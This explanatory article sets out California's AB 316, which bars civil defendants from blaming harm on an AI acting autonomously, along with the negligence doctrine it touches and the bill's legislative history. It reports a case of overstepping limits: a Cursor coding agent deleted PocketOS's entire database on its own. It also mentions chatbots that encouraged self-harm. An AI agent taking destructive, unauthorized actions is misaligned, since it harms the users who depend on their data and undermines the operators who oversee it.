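# California AB 316 and the ban on blaming an autonomous AI in civil lawsuits

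## What the law says and the tort rules it acts on

AB 316 is a California statute that bars defendants in civil lawsuits from arguing that an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused the harm autonomously, that is, by its own operation with no human directing it. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to any person or company that developed, modified or used the system. The barred argument is usually called the "autonomy defense", a term that appears in the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill. The ban is section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, numbered as an offshoot of section 1714, the short provision on carelessness that underlies much of California's injury law.

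The statute gives injured people no new right to sue. A plaintiff (the person suing) still has to prove everything she had to prove before. The statute changes only what the defendant may argue in response.

### The text of section 1714.46

The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) on 13 October 2025. Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect a physical or virtual environment.

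Subdivision (b) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The argument "shall not be a defense", and the defendant "may not assert" it. Read literally, the first phrase means that the argument fails even if every fact in it is true, and the second means that the defendant cannot raise it at all. The ban applies once the plaintiff alleges that the AI caused harm, even if no one has yet shown that the AI did anything.

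Subdivision (c), the saving clause, lets a defendant still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of comparative fault, meaning the share of blame that belongs to another person or entity. The Senate added the subdivision in September 2025, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), described the amendment as a clarification.

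That is the whole statute, with no testing requirement, fine or regulator. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a University of San Diego group that co-sponsored the bill, called it "operatively a single sentence" in its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025).

Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims, and defendants may still offer evidence in rebuttal, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, made the same point to the committee with some regret because it wanted a fuller liability regime for AI. Even with the burden of proof unchanged, the Senate Appropriations Committee thought that removing a defense might make plaintiffs more likely to win and encourage some to file who otherwise would not have, the Office of Senate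 Floor Analyses reported.

### A deleted database

In April 2026 an AI agent wiped the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over several steps with little human direction. This one was Cursor, a coding tool from a San Francisco company, and it deleted the database in about nine seconds, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings, but PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, later confirmed that the data had been restored. The apology that the agent generated afterwards included the words "I decided to do it on my own", according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

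Now take an invented case along the same lines. A software company's agent deletes a rental firm's bookings, nobody can recover them, and the firm sues. The software company's lawyers draft a reply:

> We tested the agent before we used it. We had advised the rental firm to keep its own copies. The agent deleted the records on its own, so we are not liable.

Section 1714.46 bars the argument in the last sentence. The lawyers can keep the other two sentences, and they can still argue that the company took reasonable care or that the rental firm caused part of its own loss. They cannot argue that the agent is a separate wrongdoer whose independence frees the company from liability. If the rental firm also sued the agent's developer, the developer could not use that argument either.

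The Children's Advocacy Institute compared the rule to a dog-bite case, in which the negligent owner of a dangerous dog cannot shift the blame to the dog. Barring that excuse does not prove the owner was negligent, so the rental firm would still have to prove that the software company was.

### What a negligence plaintiff has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, and negligence is the tort of carelessness. Section 1714(a) makes everyone responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. From this rule California courts have built a claim with four elements:

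1. **Duty:** the defendant owed a legal duty to use care.
2. **Breach:** the defendant fell short of that duty.
3. **Causation:** the breach caused the plaintiff's injury, both in fact and in law.
4. **Damages:** the plaintiff suffered a loss that the law compensates.

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the model instruction that judges read to jurors, has them decide whether the defendant was negligent, whether the plaintiff suffered harm, and whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. The instruction leaves out duty because that is a question of law, which the judge decides.

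The judge presumes that everyone owes everyone else ordinary care, and makes an exception only where public policy clearly supports one. *Rowland v. Christian*, a 1968 California Supreme Court decision, lists the factors to consider, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct connects to it, the moral blame involved, the burden a duty would impose, and whether insurance for the risk is available.

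One exception could defeat the rental firm's negligence claim whether or not AI was involved. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court found no tort duty to guard against purely economic loss, meaning lost money that does not arise from injury to a person, reputation or physical property. The firm's vanished bookings look much like that kind of loss. Section 1714.46 does not create the missing duty, so the firm might do better to sue on its contract.

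The jury usually decides whether a defendant breached its duty, by comparing the defendant with a reasonably prudent person in the same circumstances. Assembly staff illustrated this with an invented company, XYZ Corp., that sells navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips recommended safety protocols and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. When a car reaches an unmarked road closure, the AI misreads the data and accelerates, and the car badly injures a pedestrian. A reasonable company would have tested for road closures, so XYZ breached its duty. The damages are the pedestrian's medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering.

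The breach in this example is that people released software without testing it properly. The AI's "decision" to accelerate is how that breach led to harm. In the staff's view, the pedestrian wins under AB 316 by showing flaws in XYZ's design or testing, whatever the AI "decided". If XYZ had designed the software well and tested it thoroughly, she would have a much harder case, even with the autonomy defense banned.

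### Causation in fact

Causation has two parts, and the autonomy defense has a different bearing on each.

The factual part is whether the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), conduct is a cause if it was a "substantial factor", meaning that a reasonable person would say it played a part in the harm, and that the part was neither remote nor trivial. Other causes may have contributed as well. Usually the conduct must also pass the "but for" test, which it fails if the same harm would have happened without it. Courts don't apply that test when two independent forces were each enough to cause the harm, for example if two unconnected programs wipe the same database in the same minute. If they did, each defendant could avoid liability by blaming the other.

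"Conduct" here means the careless act or omission on which the plaintiff bases her claim. The Judicial Council contrasts it with a mere event in the chain of causes, such as an alarm clock's failure to ring that puts someone at the scene of an accident at the wrong time. The rental firm therefore has to prove more than that the agent deleted its bookings. It must identify a failing by the company, such as giving the agent unrestricted access to live records, and show that this failing probably led to the loss. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant.

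Ordinary negligence law already made it a weak defense for a company to argue that its AI agent's own operation was also a cause of the harm. In the July 2026 text of its instruction on multiple causes, the Judicial Council of California (2026) tells jurors that a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor stays responsible even if "some other person, condition, or event" played a substantial part as well. An AI's unplanned action fits easily under "condition, or event". For a careless defendant to escape liability entirely, the AI's action had to break the causal chain between the defendant's negligence and the harm, which is a question for the legal part of causation.

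### Proximate cause and foreseeability

Every event has causes that run back indefinitely, so the law limits how far back responsibility extends. Lawyers call this limit proximate cause, though some California decisions use that term for both parts of causation together. The limit depends on how closely the conduct and the injury are connected, and on public policy.

Much of a negligence case depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. The judge considers it at a general level when deciding duty, by asking whether this category of carelessness is likely enough to cause this kind of harm. The jury then considers it on the facts of the case, both in deciding whether the defendant was careless and in deciding whether the carelessness was a proximate cause of the injury.

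In *Chanda v. Federal Home Loans Corp.* (2013), a California appeals court required only that the "general character of the event or harm" be foreseeable, not its precise nature or how it came about. Nobody at the software company could have predicted the exact steps by which the agent went from a routine task to emptying the database. But a jury could find the harm foreseeable simply because data loss is a familiar risk of giving any program permission to delete data.

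### Superseding cause

Sometimes a later event is so far outside what anyone would have expected that the law relieves the earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. Such an event is a superseding cause. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a defendant who blames a third party's later misconduct must prove four things:

1. The third party acted after the defendant did.
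2. A reasonable person would consider the third party's conduct a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation.
3. The defendant did not know, and had no reason to expect, that the third party would act negligently or wrongfully.
4. The harm was of a different kind from what one could reasonably have expected from the defendant's own conduct.

The instruction refers to a third party, but the doctrine is broader. The Judicial Council's notes quote a definition that covers an act of a third person "or other force", and they cite a 2014 decision under which an unforeseeable bankruptcy can qualify. So before 2026 a defendant could at least have tried to argue that an AI system's act qualified too. Assembly staff were referring to this argument when they wrote that the bill would stop defendants from pointing to an AI's autonomous conduct as an "independent cause".

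The superseding-cause argument would have been weak in the deletion case. The company chose an agent because it could act without supervision, so it would struggle to call unsupervised action extraordinary, and lost records are the harm one would expect from careless access controls. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis by the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, doubts that the defense would succeed and reports no known California case that had used it. It also expects that an AI will eventually do something that its owner did not want and that nobody can trace to a human design choice. In such a case the argument would have had some force, and the ban could decide who wins.

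### Denials and affirmative defenses

A defendant can fight a negligence claim by denying one of its elements. The plaintiff still has the burden of proof, so the defendant can win without proving anything if the plaintiff's evidence falls short. An affirmative defense defeats or reduces liability even if the plaintiff proves her case, but the defendant must plead and prove it. Superseding cause and the plaintiff's own negligence are both affirmative defenses. For the latter, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026) requires the defendant to show that the plaintiff was negligent and that her negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. Proving both reduces her damages by her percentage of responsibility.

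The rental firm's case shows how the replies sort out:

| The software company's reply | What kind of reply it is | Who bears the burden | Under section 1714.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We tested the agent and limited its access." | Denial of breach | Rental firm | Open |
| "A server failure that night would have destroyed the records anyway." | Denial of causation in fact | Rental firm | Open |
| "An intruder took over the agent in a way nobody could have expected." | Superseding cause | Software company | Open |
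| "The rental firm carelessly kept no copies." | Plaintiff's comparative fault | Software company | Open |
| "The agent did it on its own, so we are not liable." | Autonomy defense | None, since the company may not raise it | Barred |

The saving clause slightly blurs this distinction by listing evidence on causation and foreseeability under "affirmative defense", although the plaintiff must prove causation.

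### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable however careful it was. California applies this rule to certain defective products, dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities. TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill, warned that AB 316 would in effect impose strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's staff answered that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability", and the law firm Baker Botts reads the enacted statute the same way. The text supports that reading. AB 316 limits what a defendant may argue, so a plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove it, and claims subject to strict liability before 2026 remain so.

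Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. The standard example is an employer, who is liable for harm that an employee causes while acting within the scope of the job. The law also speaks of a "principal" who is liable for an "agent", meaning a person or company acting on the principal's behalf, whereas an AI agent is software. The committee's staff wondered whether the two senses of "agent" might be confused in court, with the owner of a rogue AI arguing that the system had acted outside the scope of its duties, as an employer might argue about a worker who caused harm on a private errand.

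## The argument the law bans and how the bill took shape

In one form of the autonomy defense, an owner compares a rogue AI to an employee on a private errand. The defense has two other forms, and debates about AB 316 tend to conflate all three because under each, the AI is to blame and nobody has to pay damages. But the three start from different premises, so a court could reject one without rejecting the others.

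### Three forms of the autonomy defense

The invented software company, whose agent deleted a rental firm's bookings, could argue that the agent is a legal actor in its own right and that the rental firm has sued the wrong party. A court could accept this separate-actor argument only if it held that software can owe duties and commit wrongs, as a person or a corporation can. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that a victim with only the AI to blame would recover nothing, because an AI has no bank account or liability insurance. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a similar warning from Michael Duffy, who wrote in the *Monash University Law Review* in 2023 that a push for legal personhood for AI could let the companies that profited from developing it avoid liability for the harm it does.

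The lawyers could instead accept that the agent is only software and call its deletion of the records a superseding cause. An event can qualify without being a person's act, so this argument needs no new kind of legal person. The company could even admit that it was careless to give the agent access to live records, and still argue that it isn't liable because nobody could have expected the deletion. This form of the argument is the most dangerous for a plaintiff because she can lose even after proving carelessness. California State Assembly staff gave it most of their attention. They tied it to the rule on intervening causes in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, and worried that an AI's decisions might not trace back to any human's oversight. Their examples were an AI that misdiagnoses a patient and one that generates defamatory text.

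Or the lawyers could argue that the agent left its assigned task, like the worker on a private errand, because the company told it to clear out some test records and it wiped the live database. Staff of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this possibility *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond its powers".

This off-task argument looks weak even without AB 316. It answers only a claim that the company is liable for the agent's wrong. The rental firm would more likely sue over the company's own carelessness in giving the agent access to live records, and the agent's departure from its task doesn't answer that claim. The argument also depends on the premise that the agent is a separate actor, because vicarious liability requires someone else to be liable first, and software is not legally liable for anything.

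Section 1714.46 does not distinguish among these arguments. It bars a defendant from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", and it does not define "autonomously". Those words clearly cover the separate-actor argument. They also cover a superseding-cause argument in which the superseding event is only the AI's own unprompted action, although courts will have to decide where that argument ends and the causation evidence permitted by the saving clause begins. A lawyer might present the off-task argument as a point about the agent's authority and avoid the word "autonomy". That seems unlikely to work, since an AI that departs from its instructions unprompted is a clear case of autonomous action.

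### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Legislators used one real example, the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). This small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal concerned a bereavement fare, the reduced price that Air Canada offers people who travel because a close relative has died.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to the airline's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced rate after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page, which said that customers could not claim the rate after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline. An employee put the reduced fare at about $380 each way (all amounts in the case are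 in Canadian dollars), but there was no evidence that the two discussed claiming it after travel.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and exchanged emails with Air Canada for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the problem, but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt claimed $880 without a lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada.

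The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, as a customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on its website, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another or know which part to trust. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never filed a copy.

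The case became famous for Air Canada's other argument, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. The airline did not explain why. Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

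The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's argument, although a press account that Senate staff reproduced attributes it to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument was stranger because, taken literally, it meant the airline would not have been liable for information from its human employees either.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. (Two slips of $10 in the decision's arithmetic left Moffatt $20 short.)

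The case has very little value as a precedent for California. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in another country, and Air Canada gave no reasons for the argument that the tribunal rejected. The airline also provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the decision does not settle whether the chatbot was AI as defined in section 1714.46 or a set of scripted replies.

### A defense that hardly anyone had tried

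Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee wrote in May 2025 that they knew of no case in the United States in which a defendant had raised the autonomy defense, successfully or otherwise. Air Canada's was the only attempt they had found anywhere. They called the bill "largely preemptive". Defendants in AI cases had relied on other arguments: that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, that the plaintiff had failed to prove negligence or a product defect, or that Section 230 blocked the claim. (Section 230 is the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.)

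However, the same staff elsewhere in the analysis described an AI's autonomy as a defense that courts "currently weigh" case by case, which cannot be right if no court had ever seen it.

Baker Botts's summary of the enacted law says AB 316 ends a defense that "some AI developers have attempted to assert". Its only example is Air Canada, a company that deployed a chatbot, and the firm considers the defense to have always been legally questionable. The Children's Advocacy Institute gave the governor one more example, a chatbot company called Glimpse AI. When a researcher complained that Glimpse's chatbot was encouraging suicide, the company declined to act, saying moderation would be "censorship" of its AI's "language and thoughts". Glimpse made this free speech claim outside of any lawsuit, and it did not argue that the AI was liable in its place.

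The evidence therefore favors the committee staff. Neither Baker Botts nor the bill's sponsor, who had good reason to look, named an American case in which someone had used the argument. The staff's search cannot rule out that a lawyer tried it in a case that settled, or in a trial court whose rulings were not published.

### The text and the votes

Maggy Krell, a Democrat from Sacramento, introduced AB 316 in the Assembly on 24 January 2025. The first version applied to any defendant "that developed or used" AI. Krell amended this to "developed, modified, or used" on 28 April. Without "modified", a company that altered somebody else's model might have argued that it had not "developed" anything. The Senate added a saving clause on 2 September. The wording of the ban itself stayed the same, as did the definition of AI, which Krell took from a 2024 law that set a uniform definition for California's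 codes.

The bill met almost no resistance from legislators. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), a page from a service that tracks legislation, gives the full record:

| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0 | "Developed or used" |
| 6 May | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–2 | "Modified" added |
| 19 May | Full Assembly | 70–1 | "Modified" added |
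| 24 June | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12–0 | "Modified" added |
| 29 August | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 | "Modified" added |
| 8 September | Full Senate | 38–0 | Saving clause added |
| 9 September | Full Assembly, agreeing to the Senate's changes | 78–0 | Saving clause added |

Lowenthal and McKinnor were the only legislators who ever voted against the bill. Both opposed it in the privacy committee, but Lowenthal supported it on the Assembly floor, where it passed 70 to 1 with only McKinnor opposed. The bill did not yet include the saving clause, so the Assembly passed a ban with no stated exceptions.

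### The sponsors and their reasons

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. AB 316 had two sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety. Labor unions, privacy groups and consumer groups also supported the bill, as did the Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' association whose members would bring many of the lawsuits it affects.

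Both sponsors came to AI from campaigns over social media and children, and they mainly argued that courts take too long to settle questions of liability. The Children's Advocacy Institute complained that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner store, and had spent another 20 years working out how negligence law applies to social media companies without finishing. In California, the median appeal alone takes about a year and a half. The Organization for Social Media Safety expected social media companies to argue that the AI that selects what users see should be held responsible for the result instead of the company. It wanted the Legislature to settle the question before those companies could litigate it for decades.

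The institute's other main argument was deterrence. Makers and users of other machines take care partly because carelessness can cost them money, and a company that could blame its AI would have less reason to be careful. Krell made the same point to her colleagues, saying the bill would encourage companies to vet AI products before using them.

The institute also argued that the bill would reduce litigation. If companies cannot raise the defense, they cannot file motions about it, fight over evidence for it or appeal when it fails, and they have one less reason to delay a settlement. The institute presented the bill to the governor as a way to promote safety without regulating AI or creating a government program. That was probably shrewd, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a far more ambitious AI safety bill, the year before. But in the same letter, the institute quoted warnings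 that AI could wipe out humanity, and argued that, given the risk of catastrophe, the state should at least give developers and users a reason to be careful by making their responsibility clear.

The sponsors described real harms, but the record before the Legislature did not connect those harms to the autonomy defense. Krell and the institute both pointed to chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves. According to the Assembly staff, defendants in AI lawsuits were making other arguments, and AB 316 did not bar them.

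### Strict liability by the back door

Three business groups opposed the bill: TechNet, a network of technology executives; the California Chamber of Commerce; and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

TechNet's chief objection concerned strict liability. It reasoned that a defendant who cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously also cannot argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the company designed the system diligently, or that the user made a mistake. A plaintiff would then need to show little more than that an AI was involved. TechNet predicted frivolous lawsuits and less investment in AI.

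The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's staff denied that the bill changed the basis for liability, and the rental firm's case supports this. Under strict liability, the firm could win by proving that the agent deleted its bookings and that it lost money as a result. Under AB 316, to win a negligence claim, the firm must also prove that the software company was careless. One of the bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute, described the aim in terms of fault. In *Support and Co-Sponsorship of AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, it wrote that the bill repeats the principle that those who "foreseeably cause harm" should pay for it.

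TechNet's worry about foreseeability did have some basis. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff had written that an AI's autonomy might lead defendants to argue that it "acted unforeseeably", and that the bill "seeks to foreclose" that argument. Foreseeability is part of every negligence case. A company that could not contest it would lose one of its main defenses, though it would not face strict liability, because the plaintiff would still have to prove a breach of duty. The text that the Assembly passed in May did not address TechNet's concern.

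### Lost evidence and bad timing

By June, TechNet had joined the California Chamber of Commerce in a narrower objection. They told the Senate that they understood the wish to stop defendants from blaming an autonomous AI. But they feared that courts would read the ban too broadly and exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of other parties.

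For example, the software company's logs might show that an intruder had taken control of the agent, or that an employee of the rental firm had typed the command that set off the deletion. Either would be evidence about what the AI did and why, so the rental firm's lawyers could object that the company was indirectly blaming the AI, and a cautious judge might agree. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that the bill stops defendants only from asserting that the AI caused the harm on its own, and that they could still present relevant evidence. That was a fair reading of the bill, but no court would have had to follow it.

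Chamber of Progress objected to the timing. California was still debating how to divide responsibility among the companies that build AI models, the companies that build products on them, and the people who use those products. The group complained that AB 316 skipped that debate and went straight to restricting what defendants may argue. The group also predicted a "flood of torts" against AI companies at every level, which would discourage investment in an industry that, by the industry's own count, pays California more than $20 billion a year in taxes.

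The privacy committee's staff found it "not clear" why the bill was premature. They asked what good would come of letting a defendant blame its AI tool, and what recourse that would leave an injured person. They also drew on an essay on cyberspace law in which Judge Frank Easterbrook argued that general legal principles can handle most problems a new technology raises. In cases about discriminatory algorithms and price-fixing software, courts were already looking for the humans responsible. The staff accepted that this might become harder as AI improves, and left it to the Legislature to keep considering whether liability law needs an update.

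Chamber of Progress was right that the bill does very little to determine who should pay, but that is a weak reason to wait. The Legislature can rule out one argument, which nobody defended on its merits, and still settle the larger questions later.

### The cost to courts and public agencies

The Senate Appropriations Committee considered only AB 316's cost to the state, which its staff described as unknown but potentially significant. On 7 July the committee moved the bill to its suspense file, where it holds bills that may cost the state money, and it released the bill at the end of August.

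The staff expected costs from two sources. First, the ban might encourage more lawsuits. An eight-hour day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time, so ten extra days would cost about $105,000, and the staff thought the total could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Because the state does not fund its courts by workload, new cases could also delay everyone else's. Second, government agencies use AI themselves. The staff noted that police already use it to write reports and that criminal justice agencies use it to assess risk. State and local agencies might face more liability for such uses and pay more for insurance.

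This forecast seems to contradict the Children's Advocacy Institute's promise of less litigation, but both could be true if there were more lawsuits with fewer disputed points in each. Both also rest on the assumption that defendants would otherwise have used the autonomy defense often, or won with it. The Legislature had seen no American case in which a defendant tried it, so the effect may be small either way.

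### The September amendment and the signing

The saving clause addressed the objection about lost evidence in nearly the same words the objectors had used. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had named causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other parties. The clause protects evidence relevant to "causation or foreseeability" and to the "comparative fault of any other person or entity".

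It also removed much of the basis for the strict liability objection, which had rested on the loss of those same arguments. It did not address Chamber of Progress's complaint about timing or another of TechNet's criticisms, that the bill gives courts no method for assigning responsibility when developers and users are both involved.

Assembly staff did not fully revise their account of the bill to reflect the new clause on foreseeability. Their September analysis describes the clause, then repeats the old sentence about barring the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. A court that uses the legislative history to interpret the saving clause will find support for both sides.

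It is uncertain whether the amendment ended the opposition. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor on 10 September that it had. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses still listed TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents, but it had last checked on 2 September, the day of the amendment, and the two groups may not have responded by then. Chamber of Progress was no longer on the Senate's lists of opponents by June.

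Newsom signed the bill on 13 October 2025, and it became Chapter 672 of that year's statutes. In a statement from her office, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called the bill a "simple but powerful guardrail" and predicted that it would hold up as the technology evolves.

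## Which defendants, systems and lawsuits are covered

Section 1714.46 defines "artificial intelligence" but not "developed", "modified", "used", "action" or "harm", which determine how far AB 316's ban extends. Courts will therefore start from the ordinary meanings of these words. Under those meanings, the ban covers almost everyone who builds or works with AI, and almost any civil suit under California law over harm done since the start of 2026. The hard cases involve companies that only supply computing power, lawsuits by public prosecutors, and AI systems that a developer released before the ban began.

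### "Developed, modified, or used"

Baker Botts reads the three verbs as covering the entire supply chain. That includes the maker of a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other companies build on), companies that fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data, integrators that build it into products, and businesses that buy those products.

| Defendant | Verb that fits | Covered? |
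|---|---|---|
| Maker of a foundation model | Developed | Yes |
| Company that fine-tunes the model | Modified | Yes |
| Integrator | Used, and often modified | Yes |
| Business customer | Used | Yes |
| Employer that screens applicants with AI | Used | Yes |
| Public agency | Used | Yes, but it keeps its immunities |
| Private individual | Used | Yes |
| Publisher of open model weights | Developed | Yes, with some doubt about altered copies |
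| Cloud host that only runs a customer's model | Perhaps used | Doubtful |
| Website that only stores models for download | None | Probably not |

A business customer is covered even if it knows little about how the model works. The text does not require a defendant to know that it is using AI, so a supplier could bring a customer under the ban by adding an AI feature in a routine software update.

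Liebert Cassidy Whitmore, a law firm, warned public agencies and nonprofits in *AB 316* (2025) that employers may be liable for discrimination that a worker or applicant attributes to an AI tool. Discrimination law already allowed such claims, and section 1714.46 only removes the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Public agencies have some extra protection because California's Government Code makes them liable for injuries only where a statute says so. The saving clause preserves that protection.

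AB 316 has no exception for consumers. A man who asks a chatbot to write a restaurant review and posts it unread has used AI. If the review falsely says there are rats in the kitchen and the restaurant sues him for defamation, he cannot defend himself by saying that the chatbot made up the claim on its own.

Whether the law covers cloud hosts is less clear. The statute refers to a defendant who "used" AI, and in ordinary English a company that rents out servers does not use every program its customers run on them. A plaintiff could argue that hosts profit from that use, and point to the Children's Advocacy Institute's statement, which Assembly staff reproduced, that the bill is aimed at "the persons who profit from the development and use of AI". But profiting from someone else's use of AI is different from using it. The host's position is much weaker if it sells access to a model as its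 own service, because it is then using the AI in its business.

A company that trains a model and publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's outputs, has plainly developed that model. But anyone can download the weights and retrain them. If a stranger removes the model's safety training and the altered version injures someone, the publisher could argue that this version is a different AI, which only the stranger developed. A court would probably reject that argument, since the Legislature added "modified" to bring in more defendants and gave no sign of wanting to release the original developer. The publisher could still blame the stranger under the saving clause.

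### Somebody else's AI

AB 316 applies only if the AI that allegedly caused the harm was, in the words of the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, "developed, modified, or used by the defendant".

This matters when the AI belongs to an outsider. Suppose a thief's AI agent breaks into the invented software company and deletes the rental firm's bookings, and the firm sues the company for poor security. The company had nothing to do with the thief's agent, so the ban does not stop it from arguing that the agent acted autonomously. It would still have to prove a superseding cause under the ordinary rules, which could be hard because break-ins are a familiar result of poor security.

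The ban also applies only to defendants. If the software company says that the rental firm's own AI helped cause the loss, section 1714.46 does not stop the firm from replying that its AI acted autonomously. If the company countersued, the firm could no longer make that argument, because it would then be a defendant too. The legislative analyses do not discuss this gap, which looks like an oversight.

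### What counts as AI

The statutory definition covers a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". The similar definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, suggests that this means AI systems differ from one another in autonomy, not that each system's autonomy must be adjustable. On that reading, a system with very little autonomy still qualifies, so the definition would cover a medical tool that only suggests a diagnosis and leaves the decision to a doctor.

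The requirement that an AI "infer" how to produce its outputs excludes ordinary software from the definition. The Assembly privacy committee's staff contrasted traditional automated systems, which follow a program to a predictable result, with machine learning systems, which learn the relationship between inputs and outputs without explicit programming. A thermostat that switches on at 18 degrees, a payroll formula and a telephone menu all fall outside the definition because a person wrote their rules.

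The law still covers many kinds of systems. The same staff listed search engines, social media algorithms and "frontier" (most advanced) models, and described Netflix's recommendations as AI. The Children's Advocacy Institute devoted much of its letter to the systems that choose what children see on social media. A plaintiff therefore does not need to show that the system could hold a conversation or carry out a plan.

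Some systems are hard to classify as AI or not. A lender may use a formula that a computer fitted to the records of past borrowers and that never changes afterwards. Learning from data suggests AI, but applying the formula to a new borrower is simple arithmetic, so courts could decide either way.

A defendant can dispute that its system is AI or that it used the system, because the word "alleged" in subdivision (b) applies only to whether the AI caused the harm. But a defendant would gain little from showing that its system is not AI. To use the autonomy defense, it would then have to persuade the court that the system was too simple to be AI yet independent enough to be blamed for the harm.

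### Civil suits, criminal cases and arbitration

The privacy committee's staff wrote that the bill "applies to any civil action". The Assembly's final analysis mentions defamation, malpractice and product liability, but the bill isn't limited to torts. If the rental firm sued on its contract, the ban would apply to that claim too. "Harm" is broad enough to include lost money and a damaged reputation, although other rules may prevent a plaintiff from recovering for them.

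The ban does not apply to criminal cases. The Legislature titled the bill an act "relating to civil actions" and wrote of harm to a "plaintiff", and Krell's office described it as a limit on "civil defendants". The word "action" alone would not settle the question, because California's Code of Civil Procedure uses it for both civil and criminal cases. A criminal defendant can still argue that an AI acted without his knowledge, which would usually mean denying that he had the required intent.

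It is less clear whether the ban covers civil suits by public prosecutors. California's attorney general can sue a company for civil penalties over unfair business practices, with the People of the State of California as the plaintiff. The ban requires an allegation of "a harm to the plaintiff", but the people harmed in such a case are usually particular customers, so a company could argue that the ban does not apply. The attorney general would answer that unlawful business practices harm the public as a whole, and that the Legislature can hardly have meant to give a company more defenses against the state than against its own customers. That answer is sensible, but the statute would have been clearer without the words "to the plaintiff".

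Many consumer and employment contracts require arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge. The better view is that an arbitrator deciding a claim under California law must also apply California's rules about what counts as a defense, including the "shall not be a defense" rule in section 1714.46. A company could argue that the section does not apply because an arbitration isn't an "action," which usually means a case in court. Even if the section applies, courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award because of a legal mistake, so a plaintiff whose arbitrator ignored the ban might have no remedy.

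### Harm done before 2026

Section 1714.46 does not mention harm done before it took effect. If the software company's agent deleted the bookings in November 2025 and the rental firm sued in March 2026, the firm would argue that the ban applies because the case began after the law took effect.

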